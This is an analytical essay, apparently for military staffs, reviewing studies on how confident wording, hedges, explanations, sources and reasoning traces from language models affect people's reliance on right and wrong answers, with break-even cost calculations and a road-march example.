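Hedges can also become routine. Over half of the people who saw them thought the system had failed to find a good answer, which is the desired interpretation. A few thought that it was avoiding blame, or that its makers had programmed it not to give medical advice. Officers who see the same caveat at the bottom of every page will presumably come to think it is there to avoid blame or because the system was programmed to include it.

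### Confident wording in other languages

Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, which makes the language a useful test case. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first had three models from 2024 answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, adding a phrase to indicate confidence. Native or advanced speakers sorted the phrases from GPT-4o, the best of the three, into strong, moderate and weak.

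The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Each person saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", then decided whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

The study's measure of risk multiplies two rates. The first is how often a confidently worded answer is wrong, and the second is how often people rely on confident wording. For GPT-4o in English,

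0.1126 × 0.6634 = 0.0747

so when GPT-4o gives a confidently worded answer, there is about a 7.5% chance that the answer is wrong and that the reader relies on it. In Japanese, the same calculation gives 0.1485 × 0.7891, or 11.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, it gives 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

These risks apply only to confident answers. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English replies, so people would rely on a confident but wrong answer in about 3% of all English replies. The calculation multiplies two rates from different sets of questions and assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. That had to be true in the experiment, because participants did not see the answers themselves. An officer would presumably notice an absurd figure, such as 40,000 tanks in a brigade, so the real risk is lower where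 the reader knows enough to object.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, apparently because they took the hedges as ordinary politeness. In a multinational headquarters, a caveat may therefore have less effect once it is translated. Hedges would probably also have less effect on any staff that sees one in every paragraph, though the study compared languages and did not test that.

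Rathi and colleagues also found that plain statements with no marker of confidence, such as "The answer is", drew even more reliance than emphatic ones. Most sentences in an order or an estimate are plain statements, so the normal style of a staff product may already be about as persuasive as wording can make it.

### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are all old, and their successors get far more answers right, so fewer wrong answers reach readers. How a model responds when it lacks the answer matters just as much. Most of these experiments required the models to answer every question, but in ordinary use a model can reply "I don't know", which is a much clearer signal than a hedge.

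The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models take that option. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Every other model in the results had a rate of at least 14%.

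How often a model guesses instead of declining makes a large difference to the reader. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partly correct answers. If one guesses wrong on half of the other 40 and declines the rest, 20 of the 80 answers the reader sees are wrong. If the other guesses wrong on only 4% of its remaining 40, about two of the 62 answers are wrong.

In the October results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon beat it by 54 to 46 on a net score that subtracts points for wrong answers. A headquarters that chose its model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that more often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

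The test covers facts with known answers. A model that declines to name the capital of Kiribati may still predict what an enemy commander will do next. Nobody can check that prediction until the commander acts, so for much of an estimate the reader still depends on the model's qualifying words to judge how reliable it is.

### What "likely" means

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies, gives a percentage range for each standard term for likelihood, such as "very likely".

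| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates an analyst's confidence in a judgment, usually given as high, moderate or low, from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst can judge that an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one intercepted call. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two.

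A commander who reads "likely" in a staff estimate can assume the staff meant a 55% to 80% chance, but a language model learned the word from millions of writers, most of whom had no such precise range in mind.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose the right words for probabilities they were given. The models received sets of 100 predicted probabilities and chose from seven terms for how likely the event was, and from another seven for how certain the prediction was. On a scale where 1 means the words always rise in step with the numbers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. The other eight, most of them small, scored 0.78 or less. All nine tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

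For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. A different scoring method raised GPT-5.4 to 0.57. The models used middling phrases like "somewhat certain" whether the predictions clustered tightly or loosely. Certainty was the experiment's closest measure to confidence as ICD 203 defines it, which depends on sources as well as numbers. The result suggests that a model's statements of confidence, such as "moderate confidence", are less reliable than its statements of likelihood, such as "likely".

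Despite GPT-5.4's good result, a staff could still misread its "likely". The researchers checked its choices against published scales, including that of the UN's climate panel, on which "likely" starts at 66%. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence estimate but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. A staff can fix this mismatch by including the ICD 203 table in its instructions to the model. The harder problem is that no one gives the model a probability for the enemy's next move.

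In that case, the word can reflect only the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether it does, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict it. They then averaged the confidence behind each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely". A model could use "likely" differently from people and still pass this test if it used the word consistently.

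The models mostly did not use each hedge for a consistent level of confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge on one set of questions was off by 11 points when the researchers applied it to similar questions, and by 26 points when they applied it to a different set. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, so its choice of hedge conveyed little about how confident it was.

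The models seemed to rank their phrases in a fairly steady order from one set of questions to the next. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order every time. An officer may therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "likely" or "probably".

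These tests used question sets with short answers, and models newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 have since come out. A staff could check its own model by collecting a few hundred judgments that the model labeled "likely" and counting how many came true. ICD 203 defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance, so about that share should come true. The sample would have to include the kinds of judgment the staff makes, because GPT-5's hedges shifted most when the subject changed.

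## An experiment with 308 people on explanations

The shortest answers in the Steyvers experiment gave no reasons, and people believed them least. Besides persuading people, reasons could in principle help an officer notice a wrong answer, because the case for it ought to look weak somewhere. An explanation here means the reasons a model gives for an answer, whether or not they describe how it reached that answer.

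### Explanations before language models

In early studies of other AI systems, people usually made better decisions when the system explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that makes people agree more with such an AI will raise their score, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

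Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the options, including the wrong ones.

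On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly with the confidence figure alone and 88% with highlights added. On the book reviews, though, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people judged correctly unaided, which may have taught them to be careful.

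The LSAT result is the closest to a staff's situation. Readers followed a sensible-sounding argument that a person had written for a wrong answer. A language model can write such an argument in seconds for any wrong answer it gives.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

The main evidence on language models comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). Kim also led the experiment on medical hedges. In June 2024 they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one maths problem.

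ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants finally agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in nine of those. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer and 6.15 when they agreed with a wrong one. The numbers are too small to show that people are surer of wrong answers, but participants couldn't have identified the wrong answers from how confident they felt.

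Participants then repeated the questions with a list of suggested follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeats they gave the same final answer. Their confidence rose in 19, fell in eight and stayed the same in 20. An officer who questions a model before a briefing could easily keep the same answer and become more confident in it.

ChatGPT's explanations, its sources and whether it contradicted itself seemed to affect how much people relied on it. Nine of the 16 people also took its explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached the answer, which nobody can confirm by reading the text. The same doubt applies to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models produce before they answer.

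### How the main experiment worked

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, and published their plan for it before they collected any data. They wanted questions on which people would need help, so they took surprising facts from two National Geographic Kids books and turned them into 32 questions with two possible answers. They tried these on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Another asks whether all people are born with fingerprints. (The answer to both is no.)

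In the summer of 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT write two paragraphs for each question, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. One question was whether everybody has fingerprints. ChatGPT argued for the right answer, no, by describing a rare genetic condition that leaves people without any. It argued for the wrong answer by describing how fingerprints form in the womb and noting that even identical twins have different ones, then concluding that everybody must have them. Nearly everything in that second paragraph is true except the conclusion. A staff estimate can go wrong in the same way, with sound facts that do not support its final judgment.

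The participants were 308 American adults, and each answered eight of the questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right exactly half the time. Nobody told the participants this, but the instructions warned them that Theta's answers could be wrong even when they sounded convincing. Participants could open the links but had to promise, in effect, not to search for themselves.

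Where a cell in the table has two figures, the first is for right answers from Theta and the second for wrong ones.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap between the two rates | −11.0 points | −4.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–7) | 4.55 / 4.92 | 5.26 / 5.47 | 5.50 / 5.43 | 5.83 / 5.61 |
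| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 / 2.81 | 5.52 / 5.51 | 4.45 / 3.90 | 5.99 / 5.44 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% / 65.3% | 28.2% / 27.6% | 34.4% / 47.1% | 12.7% / 25.6% |
| Minutes spent | 1.05 / 0.89 | 1.08 / 1.05 | 1.24 / 1.39 | 1.30 / 1.44 |

The negative gaps mean that people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. This happened because the questions were about facts that most people get wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what they already believed.

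### What the explanations changed

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no explanation.

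The table also gives only weak evidence that participants became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two increases, and acceptance of right answers had more room to rise.

The participants' ratings are better evidence that they could not tell good reasons from bad. They rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

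Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask Theta a further question. After right answers, the share fell from 71.4% without an explanation to 28.2% with one, and the drop after wrong answers was nearly as large. Nobody received a reply, so these figures measure how satisfied people felt and give little indication of what a reply would have done for them. But a commander's question is often the last check on a staff's recommendation. If a well-explained paragraph has the same effect in a briefing room, some questions that would have exposed a mistake will go unasked.

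Better explanations on a different task may do better. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that it was right on 60% of them. Adding the model's explanation raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. It also raised the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one, from 27.5% to 47.5%. There were only 20 people in each group, but those are big differences, and they run against Bansal's result on the same kind of question. One plausible reason is that the reader of a logic question has the whole problem on the page and can compare the argument with it. Kim's participants could not work out from first principles whether the human brain has shrunk. (It has.)

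### What the sources changed

Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2% when Theta gave no explanation. This time the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. With sources, people also spent more time on the question, especially when Theta was wrong, and 45 of them wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because a source contradicted it.

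But participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants accepted its answer 63% of the time even after opening a link. They gave the right answer in the other 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% when they opened no link. Careful people are presumably more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

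Some of the benefit may have come without a click. Theta wrongly answered no when asked whether the eye has more than a million moving parts, but the address of one link under the answer included the words "over 2 million working parts", which gave anyone who glanced at it a reason to doubt the answer.

Kim and colleagues took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found all were real and relevant and most seemed accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might well have made wrong answers more believable, since participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible.

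Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing much of the benefit of the sources. People also clicked on the sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 paragraphs arguing for a wrong answer contained contradictions. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. In another, it wrote that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

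People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So some readers do notice contradictions, but people still accepted most of the contradicted answers, even though in two of the three texts they only had to compare two numbers to see the problem.

The comparison rests on only three texts, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions but found them afterwards. People may have known more about Brazil than about the other subjects, or found those three wrong answers less believable for some other reason. None of the paragraphs for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show how people would react to one there.

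*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, run in August 2025, in which 604 people each saw eight of the same 12 questions. This time the researchers deliberately included contradictions in explanations for both right and wrong answers. Acceptance fell from 85.2% with consistent explanations to 62.3% with contradictory ones. Accuracy stayed at 45% because people became warier of both right and wrong answers.

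Contradictions therefore help a reader only if they occur mainly in wrong answers. They did in the first experiment, but there the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for something false, so correct figures would clash with its conclusion. In a real estimate, a model may contradict itself over a detail while its main judgment is sound. Kim and colleagues also expect contradictions to matter less in long or technical texts, where they are harder to spot. This would apply to an estimate that gives one fuel figure on page two and a different one in an annex.

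### When the extra acceptance does harm

The experiment fixed Theta's accuracy at 50%, but a headquarters would use a better model than that. The results still allow a rough calculation of when explanations would do more harm than good. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that an explanation changes acceptance by as much as it did in the experiment without sources. Then, per answer,

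extra right answers accepted = 0.110 × p

extra wrong answers accepted = 0.046 × (1 − p)

If all errors matter equally, explanations lower overall accuracy only when p is below 0.046 ÷ (0.110 + 0.046), or about 0.29. If a model were right that rarely, a staff would do better to take the opposite of its advice on every yes-or-no question.

When 90% of the model's answers are right (p = 0.9), explanations lead people to accept 99 more right answers and between four and five more wrong ones out of every 1,000. Explanations then do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer does over 21 times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good.

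This figure is very uncertain because the 4.6-point rise comes from one answer per person in each condition. By a rough calculation, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 11. A rise of 11 points would lower the break-even ratio from 21 times to about nine. The result is also quite different for answers with sources, where an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7.

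| Model's accuracy | Break-even cost, no sources | Break-even cost, sources already shown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 90% | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 237 | 74 |

(Each figure shows how many times more a wrong acceptance must cost than a right one gains before explanations do net harm.)

Commercial search services increasingly show both explanations and links, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so the right-hand column may better reflect what officers will use.

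All of this is illustrative, because the acceptance rates are averages over deliberately hard trivia questions and would probably change if people learned that a model was right 90% or 99% of the time. Rejecting the wrong answer to a question with two possible answers also identifies the right one, but an officer who rejects a bad course of action still has to think of a good one.

### Where one error can cost lives

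A cost ratio of 21 is a generous margin for much of a staff's paperwork. If a model gets one summary of yesterday's supply reports wrong, somebody loses an hour correcting it, so explanations that get people to use the correct ones are probably worth having.

But if the model's answer is that the bridge will hold a column of tanks, accepting that answer when it is right saves a detour of perhaps an hour. No commander would let one bridge collapse to avoid 21 such detours, or even 237. On such a question, a persuasive explanation does more harm than good even when the model is very accurate, unless it also helps someone see that the answer is wrong.

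If the model instead predicts that the bridge will collapse, rejecting a correct prediction is fatal, while accepting a wrong one wastes an hour. A persuasive explanation is then an advantage. The risk therefore depends on what the advice is as well as how high the stakes are, and persuasive explanations seem most dangerous when they support reassuring advice.

Doctors face a similar trade-off. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions, first alone and then after they saw a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. By that count, the assistant does net harm only if spoiling a right decision does more than 4.8 times as much harm as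 correcting a wrong one does good. The physicians saw the answer and sources together, so this figure does not isolate the effect of explanations. The ratio is still far smaller than 21, even though the physicians knew the subject.

A staff using this kind of calculation would need the model's accuracy on each kind of question, because an overall score can hide large differences. A model that is right 90% of the time across a whole estimate might be right 99% of the time on the distances between towns and 50% on what the enemy will do next. The break-even cost without sources is then 2.4 times for questions about the enemy's plans, and errors about those plans are among the most damaging a staff can make.

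## When explanations help or hurt checking

An explanation can help an officer catch a mistake if it reduces the time and effort needed to check the answer. This may be why explanations did little for people's judgment in the 308-person trivia experiment but seem to have helped with the logic questions Cohen and colleagues used.

### Answers that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can check it in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but confirming one is quick. The drawn route can confirm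 the system's answer but not refute it, because a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

On this view, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. A list of every number inside a large model would describe this accurately but would be useless for checking one answer. A justification that the system makes up afterwards might be easy to check.

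Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. However, Fok and Weld themselves classified which explanations allowed checking, and they already had the results when they did.

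*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer of them.

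The researchers then gave other people the same route in words ("left, up, right"). These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighting, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. The words contained the same information, but comparing them with the maze took more work. In another version, the route turned blue once it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the possible gain, even though nothing forced them to think first.

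The maze results are good evidence about mazes, but they may not apply to staff estimates. Every wrong explanation in the mazes had a visible flaw, while the explanation for a wrong estimate may have none. Estimates also consist mostly of words, and explanations in words did not reduce over-reliance in the mazes.

### Explanations in words

Written explanations can still be easy to check when the problem is also in words. On the LSAT questions in the study by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 60% for the model itself. On visual puzzles, where students had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. In a separate experiment with 27 students, explanations of such puzzles left accuracy at about 49% but made the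 students more confident. To check a written explanation of shapes, a reader has to turn it back into a picture, much as with the written maze routes.

Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations by human experts for the LSAT questions, and students who read those got only 55.5% right. How easily people can check an answer therefore seems to depend on the particular explanation as well as the type of task, though the groups were too small to be sure.

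Some answers cannot be checked, however well they are explained. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. A student's study time and health do not settle whether the student passed, so readers had nothing to check the explanation against. Military staffs face much the same problem with predictions of what an enemy commander will do.

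### Five versions of an exam answer

Officers will often read explanations that they can follow but could not have produced. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with high-school graduates and very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether answers to eight problems from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong.

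The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups (though the percentages for two groups are consistent with 24). The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and the third saw a short summary of the trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. For the fourth group, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and for the fifth it wrote one argument for the answer and one against.

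| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

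Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The resulting gap between the two rates was as wide as with arguments for and against. The summary raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and it raised acceptance of right ones by far more.

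The last column shows what the paper calls "false trust". According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the column shows the highest rate with no explanation. A footnote attributes this exception to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. However, the researchers recruited all five groups in the same way, so the other groups presumably knew just as little.

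The significance tests in the appendix all compare arguments for and against with another format. None compares a trace with the answer alone, so none directly tests the claim about traces. Two of the 12 tests on how people judged the answers were significant. People who saw both arguments judged more answers correctly than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided explanation were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw both arguments (p = 0.017). With 12 tests, one such result could easily occur by chance. No test found a significant difference between a trace and both arguments in how well people judged the answers.

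The groups were also small. The measured gap was 14.8 points wider with the trace, but a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent puts the true change between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 34. The format that gave arguments for and against has almost the same range. All four formats may have helped, but the experiment cannot show that any of them widened the gap, or which widened it most.

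Participants also reported that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. Yet DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, without access to R1's reasoning.

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments of the answers were correct 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidy summary could remove.

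People who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of the model's answers correctly with a trace, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 46.7% with no explanation. An officer reading outside their own specialty is probably in this position. People who said they knew the answer at once did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with arguments for and against (61.5%). These subgroups are smaller still, but a knowledgeable reader could plausibly reject a correct answer after reading an argument against it.

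### Arguments for and against

One of the exam problems shows how that might happen. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and DeepSeek V3 then had to generate reasons the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step or forgetting to halve the result, but R1 had made none of them. A model can write this kind of objection to any calculation, so reading one doesn't help an officer judge whether a particular calculation is wrong.

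Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested opposing arguments as a way to help people check factual claims written to fool them. Eighty people, in groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. GPT-3.5's one-sided explanations reached the right conclusion 78% of the time. The two acceptance rates come from separating the cases where that conclusion was right from those where it was wrong.

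| What people saw with the claim | Agreed with the conclusion when right | Agreed with it when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |

(Only people who saw a one-sided explanation knew what it concluded. For the others, "agreed" means that they reached the same answer.)

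Replacing the one-sided explanation with opposing arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 21 percentage points, but also lowered acceptance of right ones by 14. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the change is worthwhile only when the model is right less than 60% of the time (21 ÷ 35). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Palod and colleagues fixed accuracy at 50%, which gave opposing arguments an advantage they would lose with a better model.

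The passages helped people check claims at least as well as opposing arguments did, but reading them took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

Si and colleagues also looked at how people chose between the two arguments. Most often, people chose the one that seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases the two arguments agreed, because the one GPT-3.5 wrote for the wrong side more or less supported the right one. Newer models can probably argue the wrong side better, so readers may no longer get this clue.

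Opposing arguments can still show a reader what to check. GPT-3.5 argued for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument for the claim put him third, and the argument against it put him fifth. A reader can't tell from the arguments which rank is right, but can see that Torre's rank is the fact to look up. Two arguments about a road march would be useful in the same way if they gave different distances.

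A developer could also show the opposing argument only when the AI's confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues tried this in 2020 but saw no clear benefit from explanations overall.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by supposing that people compare the costs and benefits of checking. A staff can make the same comparison with a simple rule. A check is worth making when

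q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check in the same units as L.

A good explanation makes an answer easier to check, makes a check more likely to catch an error, or does both. Once the model has given its answer, no explanation can change the chance that the answer is wrong, but a persuasive one can change the reader's estimate of that chance. An officer who thinks an error is unlikely will see less reason to check, so an explanation can make checking less likely even when it makes checking easier.

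### A road march of 120 km

Suppose a brigade must drive 120 km at 30 km/h, starting at 04:00, and a staff officer asks a model when the brigade will arrive. The model might write that the route is good, the drivers are experienced, and the whole brigade should be in place by 08:00 with ample time to prepare. This sounds reasonable, and the division is correct, but four hours is how long the drive would take a single vehicle that never stopped.

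The model could instead set out its figures:

| Part of the march | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 120 km ÷ 30 km/h | 4 hours |
| Halts | 2 × 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Length of the column | 300 vehicles, one every 100 m, or 30 km; 30 km ÷ 30 km/h | 1 hour |
| First vehicle leaving to last arriving | | 5 hours 30 minutes |

The last vehicle arrives at 09:30. If the model had left out the length of the column, an officer who has planned a march would notice the missing row. The officer could also ask whether 30 km/h is an average that already allows for halts. If it is, the calculated arrival time is half an hour too late.

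To apply the rule, suppose that one such estimate in ten contains a serious error (q = 0.1), that a check would find it nine times in ten (d = 0.9), and that discovering it late would mean 600 minutes of staff work on a new timetable (L = 600). A check then saves q × d × L = 54 minutes on average. Checking the table takes perhaps two minutes, so it is clearly worthwhile. With only the narrative, the officer would first have to find the distance, the planned halts and the number of vehicles. If that takes an hour, the check takes more time than it saves.

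| | Figures shown | Narrative only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check (c) | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected saving (q × d × L) | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Smallest loss that justifies the check | 22 minutes | 667 minutes |

If confident wording has convinced the officer that only one estimate in a hundred is wrong, the expected saving looks like 5.4 minutes instead of 54. That still justifies a two-minute check, so showing the figures gives some protection even when the officer trusts the model too much.

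The rule can also justify a nearly useless check. Rereading the narrative might take one minute and save an expected three, which passes the test even though rereading misses 19 of 20 errors. When several checks are possible, the officer should choose the one that saves the most time after subtracting the time it takes.

If a late arrival would leave another brigade to attack alone, L is so large that the officer should check either version. However, an officer with 20 minutes before the briefing has time to check the table but not to spend an hour gathering figures.

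Showing the figures has limits too. If the model has taken the distance from the wrong route, every sum in the table can be correct and the answer still wrong, and the officer will find out only by measuring the route on a map. A table also looks rigorous, so it might make people more willing to accept the answer without checking the sums. The experiments used mazes and logic questions, and none tested officers on march tables, so the benefit for officers is an inference.

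### Calculations in the War College trials

In 2025, staff officers had good reason to check a model's calculations. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe trials at the U.S. Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, citing a 2025 paper on the work. The models lacked "valid and reliable computational ability", real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. A march estimate needs at least computation and geospatial reasoning. The article gives no error rates, so a staff cannot get a value for q from it.

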